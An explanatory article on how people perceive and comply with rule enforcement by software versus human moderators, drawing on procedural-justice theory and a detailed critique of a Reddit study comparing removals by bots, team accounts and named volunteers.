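# Algorithmic and human rule enforcement: perceived legitimacy and compliance

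## What automated enforcement and legitimacy mean

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect rule violations and apply sanctions without a person deciding each case. Police forces use it against speeding drivers, employers against staff, and social media platforms against people who post forbidden material. Psychologists, criminologists and computer scientists study whether people accept a sanction from software as readily as one from a person, and whether they follow the rules afterwards.

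Suppose a member of a Reddit photography forum that bans advertising posts a link to their own print shop. AutoModerator, a bot that Reddit built into the site around 2015, might match the shop's address against a list, remove the post within seconds and leave a stock comment citing the rule. Alternatively, a volunteer moderator might read the post, judge it to be an advertisement, remove it and explain why in a reply under their own username. The rule and the loss are the same in both cases, but the decision-maker is different, and perhaps so is how much the removal feels like a verdict on the person who posted.

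Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, measured moderation in 107,006 Reddit communities and compared those of similar size. One of the three main dimensions on which they differed, accounting for 21% of the remaining variation, ran from "impersonal" moderation by bots with uniform rules to "personal" moderation by people using their discretion. By their estimates, a community with twice as many active users has about 2.2 times as many removed comments and slightly less than twice as many bot comments. Bot activity therefore roughly keeps pace with growth but does not relieve volunteers of the extra work.

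### From written rule to sanction

Large platforms such as Facebook and TikTok work like the photography forum, but with more steps. Staff first write the rules. A principle such as "no nudity" is too vague to apply to millions of photographs, so the company expands it into guidelines specific enough for a reviewer or a program to follow. *In a New Light*, by Venkatesh, Tyler and colleagues, describes this process as turning abstract ideas into working instructions.

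Detection comes next, sometimes after another user complains but very often without a complaint. The crudest tool is a keyword filter, which catches any post containing a listed word or web address. A classifier is a statistical model that engineers train on thousands of examples labelled as breaking the rule or not, so it can pick out posts nobody has listed in advance. The newest tool is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Engineers can give it the text of the rule and ask whether a post breaks it. Classifiers tend to misjudge satire and changing slang, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, expects language models to do better there, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

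A classifier gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, which engineers treat as a measure of how likely the post is to break the rule. The platform chooses a threshold above which it acts, and may well choose two. As a hypothetical example, the software might remove a post that scores 0.95, send one that scores 0.7 to a human reviewer, and leave up one that scores 0.2. Raising the upper threshold means fewer posts are wrongly removed, but it also leaves up more posts that break the rule or sends more of them to reviewers, which costs money.

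Engineers describe this trade-off with precision, the share of removals that were correct, and recall, the share of actual breaches that the system caught. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that the largest platforms gave the European Union for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation, and TikTok reported 0.976 and 0.938. For every 1,000 posts that broke a rule, Facebook's systems caught 520 and TikTok's caught 938, and each wrongly removed a little over twenty posts that broke none. The companies may not count in the same way, so the comparison is loose. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.0000, but nearly all posts break no rule, so a system that removed nothing would score almost as well. Worldwide, Meta's *Community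 Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at around 91% in the first half of 2026, so about one action in eleven was a mistake.

Once the platform has decided that a post breaks a rule, the sanction usually depends on the user's record. The platform removes the post and may issue a warning, suspends the account for some days after a repeat violation, and eventually bans the user. According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires a company that removes or restricts a post to send its author a "statement of reasons" with the grounds for the decision and the law or term of service it relied on. Researchers call this kind of message a removal explanation. The user can usually appeal, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) commits the company to having people make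 the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

### How much of it is automatic

Most enforcement falls between the bot and the named volunteer. Software may sort posts and decide the clear cases while people take the unclear ones. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn) describes this division of labour as typical. In other cases, a person finds the post and software handles the rest. A human moderator may also paste a saved message that reads exactly like a bot's.

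Users often cannot tell whether a person or a bot enforced a rule against them. On Reddit, a removed comment is replaced by "[removed]", whether a volunteer or a bot took it down. Reddit has also tested automatic notices to authors whose posts a moderator removed by hand without giving a reason. The notices link to the post but don't give a reason either, so an author could easily think a bot removed it.

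The best current figure for the scale of automation comes from the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which platforms must submit statements of reasons for their moderation decisions. In a six-month window in 2026, it held about 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms. Of these, 43% were fully automated, or around nine million a day. That share covers online marketplaces as well as social media, and unsafe or prohibited products are the second most common violation among the decisions.

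The 43% figure also depends on what each company chooses to call automated. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the second half of 2025 as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although Meta reported extensive automation in its transparency reports to the EU for the same months. X, formerly Twitter, marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation and on the day the post went up, a combination the researchers call implausible. The 43% is therefore probably too low, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

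TikTok reported removing about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. TikTok had 6,354 human moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and now has 3,738. At Meta, language models have taken over roughly half of the review requests that people used to handle, The Decoder reported.

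### Legitimacy and fair procedure

Venkatesh and colleagues observe that platforms took this arrangement from criminal law, where the state deters people from breaking rules by catching and punishing those who do. They think deterrence changes behaviour, "although not particularly well", and works especially poorly against the petty offences that make up most of what platforms punish. They favour relying on legitimacy instead, because people who regard an authority as legitimate feel a responsibility to follow its rules and need less watching.

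The idea comes largely from one of that group, the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. Among other things, he asked whether people should obey the law even when it goes against what they think is right. Those who felt a stronger duty to obey reported less speeding, littering and other everyday lawbreaking, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. The study relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and much of the later research has the same weakness. Legitimacy in this sense is mainly a felt obligation to obey. A fuller definition of perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to make and enforce rules and ought to be obeyed.

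Tyler also found that legitimacy depended more on how fairly the police and courts had treated people than on whether people got the result they wanted. This perceived fairness in how an authority makes a decision and treats people, apart from the outcome, is called procedural justice. Researchers usually break it into four components.

- Voice is the chance to put one's side before the authority decides. A bot that removes a post within seconds gives none, and an appeal gives it only afterwards.
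- Neutrality means applying the same rule in the same way to everyone, for reasons people can see. A keyword filter is as consistent as anything can be, although a consistent filter can still have a bad list.
- Respect is polite and dignified treatment, which on a platform comes down mostly to the wording of a notice.
- Trustworthy motives are harder to locate. A person who doubts that the authority means well may be thinking of the volunteer, of the engineers or of the company, and Venkatesh and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell whether platforms want to moderate well or only to look responsible.

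All four are separate from outcome agreement, which is whether the person thinks the decision was right. The photographer may accept that the link was an advertisement and still resent the curt message, or may find the moderator courteous but think the decision was wrong.

The criminologist Justice Tankebe objected to Tyler's definition of legitimacy. In *Viewing Things Differently* (2013), which drew on a survey of Londoners about the police, Tankebe argued that a felt obligation to obey is a poor measure of legitimacy, because people may feel obliged out of fear or because they are powerless to do otherwise. In this account, legitimacy consists of people's judgments about whether the authority acts lawfully, uses fair procedures, distributes protection and punishment fairly between people (distributive fairness), and is effective. Legitimacy may then lead people to feel obliged to obey,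 but so may other causes.

The objection is stronger for platforms, because someone who runs a shop through Instagram and agrees that they "have to" follow its rules may mean only that their customers are there. The four judgments also apply to platforms, with some adjustment. Lawfulness depends largely on whether the company keeps to its own terms, since 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced those terms and not the law, according to Commission figures reported by the news agency Agence Europe. On distributive fairness, Stenzel and colleagues point to research in which platforms deleted feminist and queer posts as "nudity" while misogynistic material kept spreading. Effectiveness is disputed at Meta. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in the company's tests its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than human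 reviewers and found 10% more violations, while employees complain that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English.

A drawback of Tankebe's scheme is that if fair procedure is part of legitimacy, it makes little sense to ask whether fair procedure causes legitimacy, which is what Tyler wanted to find out. When people in a study rate a bot's decision as fair, Tyler would treat that rating as a likely cause of legitimacy and Tankebe would treat it as part of legitimacy, but neither would accept it as evidence that those people will obey.

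### Why people keep a rule after a sanction

Suppose the photographer never advertises in the forum again. They may fear losing their account after another violation. Or they may not have known the rule. Venkatesh and colleagues think many violations on platforms come from ignorance, since most users mean well, and for those people a clear removal explanation could be enough. The photographer may instead accept the moderators' right to run the forum and now feel bound by their decisions.

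An observer who sees only that the advertising stopped cannot tell whether fear, learning or acceptance was the cause, but each leads to different expectations elsewhere. Fear should weaken wherever detection is less likely, and platform users can open a second account or move to a private group. Fear should also have more effect when software enforces the rules, because software can scan every post while a volunteer can read only some. Learning should mainly improve compliance with the rule that the message explained, and more among newcomers than long-standing members. Who sent the message should matter little if it was clear. Acceptance should extend to the forum's other rules and to places where nobody is checking, and it is the only one of the three that depends on the photographer thinking well of whoever made the decision. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of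 Content Moderation* (2022) bases its case for studying legitimacy on acceptance, arguing that users' view of the process can affect whether they believe they must follow the rules at all.

Researchers who work with platform data mostly count repeat violations (recidivism, to criminologists), which are further breaches the platform detects after a first sanction. The count can fall because of fear, learning or acceptance, but also because some people post much less after a sanction or leave, which is self-censorship. Compliance means continuing to take part while keeping to the rules, so a photographer who stops posting has no repeat violations but is not complying.

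## Why a sanction from software may not feel like a personal judgment

When a volunteer removes the photographer's advertisement, the photographer may wonder whether the volunteer dislikes them or whether other members now think less of them. They have less reason to wonder if AutoModerator removed it, because a keyword filter has no opinion of anyone. The impersonality explanation is the hypothesis that people accept automated sanctions more readily because they carry no personal judgment. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) found that Reddit users complied more and withdrew less when a bot had removed their posts, and they called this an "impersonality advantage". They measured what users did but not what users thought, so impersonality is their guess at the reason.

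The argument has three premises. A sanction from a person both penalizes the offender and conveys that person's opinion of them. That opinion causes much of the anger and withdrawal that follow. People do not believe that software has opinions. If all three are true, people should be less angry and more willing to keep taking part when software, rather than a person, imposes the same sanction for the same violation.

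### Rules applied without regard for persons

The oldest reason to expect that a sanction from software may not feel personal comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. Weber argued that people sometimes accept their rulers as legitimate out of custom or devotion to an extraordinary leader, but that in a modern state they mostly do so because they believe in the legality of the rules. Someone who pays a tax bill obeys the law and the office, not the official who signed the letter. Officials decide cases "without regard for persons", leaving out affection, hatred and anything else that escapes calculation. Weber mentioned the picture of a judge as a vending machine that takes in the facts and the fee and returns a verdict with reasons, and added that people rejected this picture indignantly.

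A keyword filter is closer to that machine than any judge was. If people see authorities as legitimate because they apply rules impersonally, they should see a filter as at least as legitimate, since it applies the same rules to the moderators' friends as to everyone else. They should also complain less about favouritism, and their appeals should mostly be about whether the rule covers their post.

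Weber's account of officials may not apply to software, though. His concept of legal authority includes written rules and a hierarchy of offices to which people can take a grievance. A secret list of banned words or a classifier's threshold of 0.95 is hardly a rule in that sense. Weber also expected conflict whenever the public cared about justice in a particular case, because such demands clash with the formal, impersonal way a bureaucracy works. He was explaining how modern authority works and had no data on how people feel when an official fines them.

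### Treatment as a sign of standing

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a reason why a sanction might hurt beyond the loss itself. Their group-value model (1988), which they developed into a relational model of authority (1992), starts from the premise that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to. People infer that standing from how the group's representatives treat them. A courteous, unbiased hearing is a sign that the group values them, and rudeness is a sign that they are marginal. Fair treatment therefore matters even when it doesn't change the outcome, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that people want a say in a decision because it helps them get the result they want.

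So treatment should matter less when the authority comes from outside the group. Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998), in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*, tested this on 117 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students took a test of "interpersonal sensitivity", believing that the graduate student who graded it came either from Berkeley or from its rival, Stanford. The grader marked some tests thoroughly, but with other students she glanced at the first page and said, "I don't have time for this." She then gave a score of 97% or 43%, assigned at random. Across this experiment, a second one and a survey of students about conflicts with university staff, good treatment was more closely related to feeling respected, and to self-esteem, when the authority belonged to the students' own group. Huo et al. (2005) describe a similar pattern at work, where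 supervisors' treatment of employees had more bearing on whether the employees accepted decisions when both had the same ethnic background.

None of these studies involved software, so applying them to a bot requires a further inference. Software belongs to no group, so its manner doesn't indicate anyone's standing in one. If a volunteer who is also a photographer replies brusquely, the offender may conclude that other photographers look down on them. An equally brusque comment from AutoModerator gives the offender no reason to think this, and they should feel less ashamed and be less inclined to stop posting.

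Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) write in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* that treatment by strangers from outside a person's community has no bearing on that person's identity, and that "people are more outcome focused" when dealing with outsiders. They raise this as a doubt about whether procedural justice can work on platforms at all, since users may not feel that they belong to a community there.

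If a sanction from software feels impersonal because software is an outsider, then its curtness does not hurt, but its courtesy does not help either. People often accept an unwelcome decision because they think the procedure was fair, which Lind and Tyler explain by arguing that fair treatment means something to them. If fair treatment by software means nothing to them, they are left with only the bad outcome. Someone who agrees that their post broke the rule may simply fix it, but someone who disagrees has had no hearing to reconcile them to the decision and may comply only for fear of the next sanction. Software should therefore do well at enforcing rules with obvious answers, such as a required tag in the title, and badly when it removes a joke as hate speech. Low expectations may soften the reaction to the joke's removal a little. Huo (2002) notes that people expect less justice from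 members of other groups, so a bot that gives nobody a hearing may disappoint them less than a volunteer who refuses to listen.

It is also unclear whether people regard software as an outsider. The photography forum's volunteers wrote the list of banned addresses, and members may see AutoModerator as the volunteers' tool. On a large platform, users may take the company's decision to use software as a sign that they were not worth a person's time. If so, the relational model predicts the opposite. Software applies rules evenly but offers no hearing and no real respect, so an authority that uses it may lose more legitimacy than it gains by being neutral.

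*The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from Yale Law School's Social Media Governance Initiative, offers some support for this reading. It reports that people who have been through enforcement often call it a "black hole of automation" in which computers screen their cases "with no regards to their individuality". Weber considered nearly the same quality a strength of bureaucracy, but these users feel disrespected by it. Many of them are also mistaken about who reviews their cases, because many platforms pay people to do it and users rarely know.

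### What people assume about machines

Whether people think a bot can judge them depends on their ideas about machines, which may have little to do with how the bot works. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a chapter on why people find digital media credible, describes a mental shortcut that communication researchers call the machine heuristic. When people learn that a machine did something, they assume that the machine was objective and unbiased and had no intentions of its own. In moderation, this shortcut would lead someone who sees the word "bot" on a removal notice to rule out a grudge without much thought.

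Since this explanation depends on the sanction being labeled as automated, it should apply equally when a volunteer pastes a message under a bot's name, and it should not apply when a bot removes a post and the user sees only "[removed]". It also doesn't depend on Lind and Tyler's theory, because a person who feels no attachment to the forum could still be relieved that nobody was targeting them.

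Sundar later built the shortcut into a broader framework in *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020). The framework, HAII-TIME, extends his Theory of Interactive Media Effects to human-AI interaction and has two routes. On the cue route, something noticeable, such as a humanlike voice or a notice that a removal was automatic, triggers a stereotype that affects the person's judgment. On the action route, people respond to what they can do with the system, because answering or correcting it, for example through an appeal form, gives them a sense of control. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) offers some evidence for the action route, since users trusted a moderating algorithm more when they could give it feedback.

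The cue route can also backfire, because people hold unflattering stereotypes of machines as well. In *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence*, a Penn State article about the framework, Sundar said people might think of machines as accurate and precise, but also as "cold and unyielding". *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) separates a positive machine heuristic from a negative one, in which people assume that machines cannot make nuanced judgments. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire to measure the heuristic, found that it includes beliefs that machines are expert, efficient and fair, but also rigid. The same label could therefore calm one person and infuriate another, and the theory does not predict which.

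According to *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025), news readers preferred automated authors in some experiments, preferred human authors in others, and hardly distinguished between them in still others. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust in a fact-checker among 291 American adults depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive heuristic.

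Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label made no overall difference to how credible or objective participants found the source, and only those who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic responded to it. The researchers suggest that people recognise such labels without letting them affect their judgments. If so, any tendency of bot labels to make sanctions feel less personal may also be weakening. But the participants were judging a tweet and had nothing at stake, whereas someone whose post has just been removed has a reason to care who removed it.

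### The urge to resist

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people who see a freedom threatened feel an urge to restore it. They may do the forbidden thing again, want it more than before, or turn on whoever threatened them. Later researchers have mostly measured this reactance as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts. A clear example is a photographer who reposts the print-shop link out of spite, with a comment about power-mad moderators.

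Zhou and colleagues suggest that bot removals provoke less reactance because users see them as rule-bound and nonjudgmental, and therefore less personally threatening. Brehm's theory offers a possible reason, which is that reactance grows when a threat implies that more will follow. A volunteer who dislikes the photographer might remove their next ten posts on any pretext, but a filter that matched one web address will not remove their landscape photos.

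However, the photographer has lost the same freedom in either case, and a filter's constant scanning may feel like a threat. People may also resent a machine telling them what to do. For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. Several users found the bot condescending and disliked taking instruction from it, and one asked whether its real purpose was to make them angry. But another user complained that volunteer moderators pushed their own agenda, and said AI moderation with human appeals was the only workable method.

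The chatbot was trying to persuade people and imposed no sanction, so they may have been resisting being lectured more than being lectured by a machine. Reactance theory predicts that people will resist a lecture whoever delivers it. A bot that removes a post and names the rule may avoid resentment partly because its message is so short.

### Feeling like a number

Some people object to automated decisions because they are impersonal. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in Britain to think aloud about invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone, for instance by refusing a loan or a promotion, or by freezing a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. The title comes from a participant who complained that a decision ignored a man's actual ability. The same participant pointed out that a borrower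 who had failed to repay might have become terminally ill, information the computer would not have. Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". But one participant, who struggled with questions about fairness, remarked that you can't really judge a computer that does what you tell it to do. That person at least seems to have found software hard to blame, much as the impersonality explanation would suggest.

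A computer made every decision in the study, so the study cannot show that people would have minded less if a bank clerk had refused the loan. Many participants also objected to predicting one person's behaviour from other people's. Some were more comfortable when the decision rested on what the person had done, and one thought a driver with many accidents deserved to pay more for insurance. Sanctions for breaking a rule usually rest on what the person has done. The objection seems weaker against a keyword filter, which reacts to a word the user typed, than against a classifier, which removes a post because it resembles other people's posts.

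Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, compared software with people to explain why workers might reject algorithms that remove managers' biases. Their explanation, "algorithmic reductionism", is that people assume an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers and considers those numbers without their context. People therefore conclude that the decision rests on poorer information and is less fair.

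In the first experiment, 199 working adults read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. Those told that division managers had chosen the workers rated the process 4.92 out of 7 for fairness, compared with 4.21 among those told that an algorithm had. Participants thought the algorithm weighed hours worked and client billing about as heavily as managers did, but gave less weight to leadership, attitude and potential. They also thought the algorithm considered more factors in total, so they objected to the kind of information it used, not the amount.

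In the second experiment, 1,654 employees of a large private university read about a possible new way of deciding on raises and layoffs. The gap was much smaller, with 3.35 for an algorithm and 3.52 for a human resources team. Whether the process emphasised measurable things, such as project completion rates, or qualities such as leadership mattered more than who decided. Telling employees that the algorithm considered leadership did not close the gap between software and people. Employees also expected to feel less committed to the university if it adopted the algorithm. On a platform, the equivalent might be posting less or leaving.

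Promotions and layoffs involve judging a whole career, while a moderator or a filter usually looks at one post. Removing a post for a missing tag doesn't require understanding the person who wrote it in depth. Reductionism should matter most when a post's meaning depends on context, as with satire or a slur that a group uses about itself, and in those cases people have reason to doubt software.

*The Gray Area* (2026) examines cases in which Reddit's moderators disagreed. Among disputed cases that involved a bot, 87% began with a bot's decision and ended with a person's, and in 93% of those the person immediately restored what the bot had removed. Human moderators who overrule a bot therefore usually find it too strict, though the figures cover only cases that somebody reopened and do not measure how often bots are wrong overall. A user can reasonably suspect that a filter removed a post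 because it failed to recognize a joke.

### Can software treat people with respect?

Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) respond to these worries in a review of research on procedural justice and content moderation. They accept that voice, explanation and respectful treatment appear to conflict with platforms' reliance on algorithms, but argue that the conflict is not inherent and that designers can build all three into automated procedures. To do so, designers need to understand what people like and dislike about algorithms.

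The Yale guide shows how this might look. An appeal form can include a box for users to explain themselves, because an "appeal" button alone gives them no voice. A notice can name the rule the post broke, instead of sending the user to the full list, and give the reason for that rule. In the guide's example, a parent who posts a photograph of their unclothed child playing in a sprinkler is more likely to comply on learning that the rule protects children from predators. The notice should also make clear whether software or a person made the decision.

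The reply is most convincing for explanation, which is information and works just as well from a bot. It is less convincing for voice. When Binns and colleagues tested their survey questions, people found it difficult to judge whether they had been able to express their views when a computer made the decision, although this was partly because the cases were hypothetical. An appeal box might give people voice if they believe someone will read what they write. The reply is weaker still for respect, if Lind and Tyler are right about why respect matters. A polite message that goes to every offender gives the photographer no information about their own standing, unless they credit the politeness to the volunteers who wrote it. But then the photographer is thinking about what the volunteers think of them. The more a notice draws attention to the people behind the software, the more it may bring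 back the personal judgment that software was supposed to remove.

### What each theory predicts

The table compares software with a person who imposes the same sanction for the same violation. Evasion means avoiding detection, such as by misspelling a banned word or opening a second account. Most entries are inferences because the theorists rarely wrote about platforms and almost never about evasion. The relational model has two rows because its predictions depend on whether people see software as an outsider or as the authority's way of treating them.

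| Theory | Compliance | Self-censorship | Anger | Appeals | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber: impersonal rules | Higher if the rules are public | No clear prediction | Lower, unless the case seems exceptional | Fewer about favouritism | No clear prediction |
| Relational model: software as outsider | Higher only if the person agrees with the decision | Lower | Lower about treatment, unchanged about the loss | Mainly to reverse the decision | Higher where detection is unlikely |
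| Relational model: software as disrespect | Lower | Higher | Higher | More, to get a hearing | Higher |
| Positive machine heuristic | Higher | Lower | Lower | Fewer | No clear prediction |
| Negative machine heuristic and algorithmic reductionism | Lower where context matters | Higher | Higher | More, asking for a person | No clear prediction |
| Reactance, if software seems less threatening | Higher | No clear prediction | Lower | No clear prediction | Lower |

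## Reddit: post removals by bots, team accounts and named moderators

Reddit is a useful place to test the impersonality explanation because people there receive much the same message from senders that seem more or less personal. If the photographer's link breaks the advertising rule, the removal explanation may come from a bot, a volunteer moderator's own account, or a team account. The forum's moderators share the team account, which usually has the forum's name followed by "ModTeam". People who get a message from it know that it comes from the moderators but can't tell which of them wrote it.

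Zhou and colleagues collected 11,795,036 removal explanations sent to 9,285,410 users in 61,261 subreddits (Reddit's forums) between 2021 and 2025. They classified each sender by username and found that bots sent 86% of the messages, personal accounts 9% and team accounts 5%. Some senders are probably misclassified, since a bot with an ordinary-looking name would be counted as a personal account. The data also leave out posts removed without an explanation.

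### How the researchers scored behaviour

Zhou and colleagues built three scores from posting records. For self-censorship, they compared how much a person posted before and after the removal:

$$L = \ln\frac{\text{posts after}}{\text{posts before} + 1}$$

Adding one to the denominator avoids dividing by zero when someone had no earlier posts. L is close to zero if the person keeps posting at about the same rate and negative if they post less. The researchers convert L into a self-censorship score, S, which lies between 0 and 1 and rises as L falls.

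Resistance depends on how many of the person's later posts moderators or bots removed:

$$r = \frac{\text{later removals}}{\text{posts after} + 1}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(r - 0.5)}}$$

R stays near 0 while r is small and climbs steeply to nearly 1 as r passes one half. The formula in the paper has 0.2 where this one has 20, but that must be a mistake, because the text gives 20 and only 20 fits the results. A person with no further removals would have a resistance score of 0.475 with 0.2 and 0.000045 with 20, and Zhou and colleagues report a median of 0.000045.

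Compliance is whatever remains when the other two are absent:

$$C = (1 - S)(1 - R)$$

C is the probability that a person neither withdrew nor resisted. The only check on whether that person's later posts followed the rules was that they stayed up.

Suppose the photographer posted 9 times before the removal and 4 times after it, with one further removal. Then L = ln(4/10), or about −0.92, and S is about 0.21. For resistance, r = 1/5, so R is about 0.0025. Compliance is 0.79 × 0.9975, or about 0.79. The compliance score is high even though the photographer now posts less than half as often and has broken a rule again.

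This is partly because "resistance" is a strict measure. Two removals among four later posts would raise the photographer's score only to 0.12, while three would raise it to 0.88. The name is also misleading, because the score measures repeat violations, and a person who never understood the rule can commit as many of those as someone defying it.

The fall in posting is weak evidence of how the photographer took the removal, too. In the researchers' baseline data on ordinary posting, L averages 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 1.023, so people's posting commonly nearly triples or drops to about a third. The values roughly follow a bell curve, so nearly one person in five would show a fall as large as the photographer's anyway. Averages over millions of people can still reveal a difference between senders.

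People who never post again create a harder problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The baseline average is finite, so the researchers must have either left these people out or replaced the zero with another value. If they did the same for people whose posts had been removed, the choice could affect the comparison a good deal. Leaving is the most complete form of self-censorship, and an analysis that drops everyone who left would count only the milder forms.

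### What followed each kind of removal

By these scores, people complied most and self-censored least after a message from a bot. Their average compliance was 0.078 higher than after a message from a team account and 0.045 higher than after one from a personal account. Their self-censorship was 0.085 lower than with team accounts and 0.072 lower than with personal accounts. Compliance averaged 0.878 after removals for formatting mistakes and 0.765 after removals for harmful or illegal content, so the compliance gap between bots and team accounts is about two-thirds as large as the gap between those two kinds of removal.

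People moderated by bots must also have scored roughly 0.03 higher on resistance (repeat violations) than people moderated by named volunteers. Compliance falls when either self-censorship or resistance rises, so with equal resistance, the 0.072 gap in self-censorship would have produced a compliance gap of about the same size. The actual compliance gap was only 0.045. The same calculation gives a difference in resistance of less than 0.01 between people moderated by bots and those moderated by team accounts.

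So the bots' advantage comes from people continuing to post, and there is no sign that they broke fewer rules when they did. This fits poorly with the idea that bots provoke less reactance, because less reactance should have led to fewer repeat violations. The researchers advise caution about any difference in resistance, which applies here too, because the median is practically zero in all three groups.

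Users' responses varied with the seriousness of the violation as well as the sender. Self-censorship averaged 0.081 after formatting violations and 0.145 after harmful or illegal content, and resistance after harmful or illegal content averaged 0.097. Bots did better than people in every category of violation, but the gap was modest for formatting and much larger for harmful content.

The impersonality explanation fits this pattern quite well. A moderator's request for a tag in the title doesn't call the poster's character into question, so using a bot removes little personal judgment. Being told by a person that one has posted something hateful is more personal. But filters and volunteers probably catch different people under the same heading. A filter reacts to a banned word, which may appear in an innocent post, while a volunteer has read the post and decided that it was abusive. The innocent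 author has more reason to carry on as before, whoever sent the message. The heading is also broad, covering copyright infringement as well as malicious and sexual content.

### Bots and people do different jobs

The main problem with the comparison is that removals were not randomly assigned to bots and people. The table shows how often each kind of sender gave each kind of reason. The columns do not add up to 100% because some messages fit no category and the table omits one very small category.

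| Reason for removal | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account issues | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Formatting or structure | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Rule or scope violations | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Content quality | 5% | 17% | 16% |
| Spam or scams | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

"Account issues" covers accounts that are too new, are unverified, or have too little karma, the points that members earn when others vote for their posts. More than half of the bots' messages therefore had nothing to do with what the person had written. A newcomer who is told that their account must be a few days older has hardly been sanctioned, because nobody has called their post bad and they only have to wait.

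These removals could produce the bots' results even if impersonality had no effect. New accounts have few earlier posts, and someone with none before the removal and four after has an L of ln(4/1), or about 1.39, which counts as a large increase in posting. Someone whose account lacks karma may also try again the next day and run into the same filter, which would count as resistance in the score. That would explain why repeat removals seem slightly more common after removals by bots.

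Volunteers are more likely to notice people who are posting unusually often, and those people tend to post less later simply because an unusual pace rarely lasts. Volunteers can also ban someone while removing the post, which AutoModerator cannot do. A banned person can no longer post in the forum, so unless researchers exclude banned people, they cannot tell a ban from self-censorship.

The different mix of removal reasons cannot fully explain the gap in self-censorship between bots and personal accounts. That gap is 0.072, which is larger than the 0.064 gap between the mildest and most serious categories, so it could not arise only from bots and people handling different categories. Bots also did better within each category. The remaining difference could come from impersonality, or from differences between the cases, people and forums within each category, and these data cannot separate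 the two.

*All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), a study of Reddit moderators' labour, also found that bots and volunteers do different work. Bots removed posts or comments in 118 of 126 subreddits, and rarely did anything else except post or pin comments in discussions. Subreddits that used bots for both jobs had a median of more than 150,000 subscribers, against more than 80,000 for those that used them only for removals. People who get a message from a bot are therefore more likely to be in a large forum, where fewer members know one another and a removal may matter less.

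Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a similar division of work, in which bots post rule reminders and flag keywords while people judge borderline posts and settle disputes. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), which compares removals by bots and by people in 340 subreddits, describes the human work as time-consuming and psychologically taxing.

A trial of a Reddit feature called Post Guidance gives more direct evidence that bots and moderators remove different kinds of posts. The feature lets moderators automatically check drafts against their forum's rules and prompt writers before they post. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports that AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts from users who had the feature than from users who did not. Removals by moderators hardly changed, rising by 2.7% (confidence interval −1.7% to 7.2%). If bots and moderators were removing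 the same kinds of posts, the prompts should also have prevented a good share of the moderators' removals.

In the same trial, among users who went on to submit a post, those with Post Guidance were 17.7% more likely to have it removed by a moderator. A likely reason is that posts AutoModerator would have stopped over a missing tag now had the tag, and reached a volunteer who found something else wrong with them. This suggests that automated enforcement leaves volunteers with the removals that a simple rule could not have settled, which are also the ones people have most reason to dispute.

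### Why team accounts did worst

People moderated by a team account withdrew the most and complied the least, which the impersonality explanation does not predict. A message from "photography-ModTeam" is less personal than one from a volunteer whose posts the photographer has been reading for years. If personal judgment drove people away, team accounts would fall between bots and named volunteers.

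Zhou and colleagues call their explanation "institutional depersonalization". They argue that a team account is "neither clearly human nor clearly automated", so people feel that they cannot appeal, and they give up. On this view, people accept an impersonal message if they know that a machine sent it, and a human message if they can find the person who sent it, but they don't accept a message from an institution with no one to talk to.

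The idea is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues proposed it after seeing the pattern and did not ask users how team accounts made them feel. It is also somewhat weakened by the fact that users can appeal through a forum's shared moderator inbox whichever account sent the explanation, though they may not realise this. AutoModerator's messages usually end by inviting the user to contact the moderators, which may make a bot's decision seem less final.

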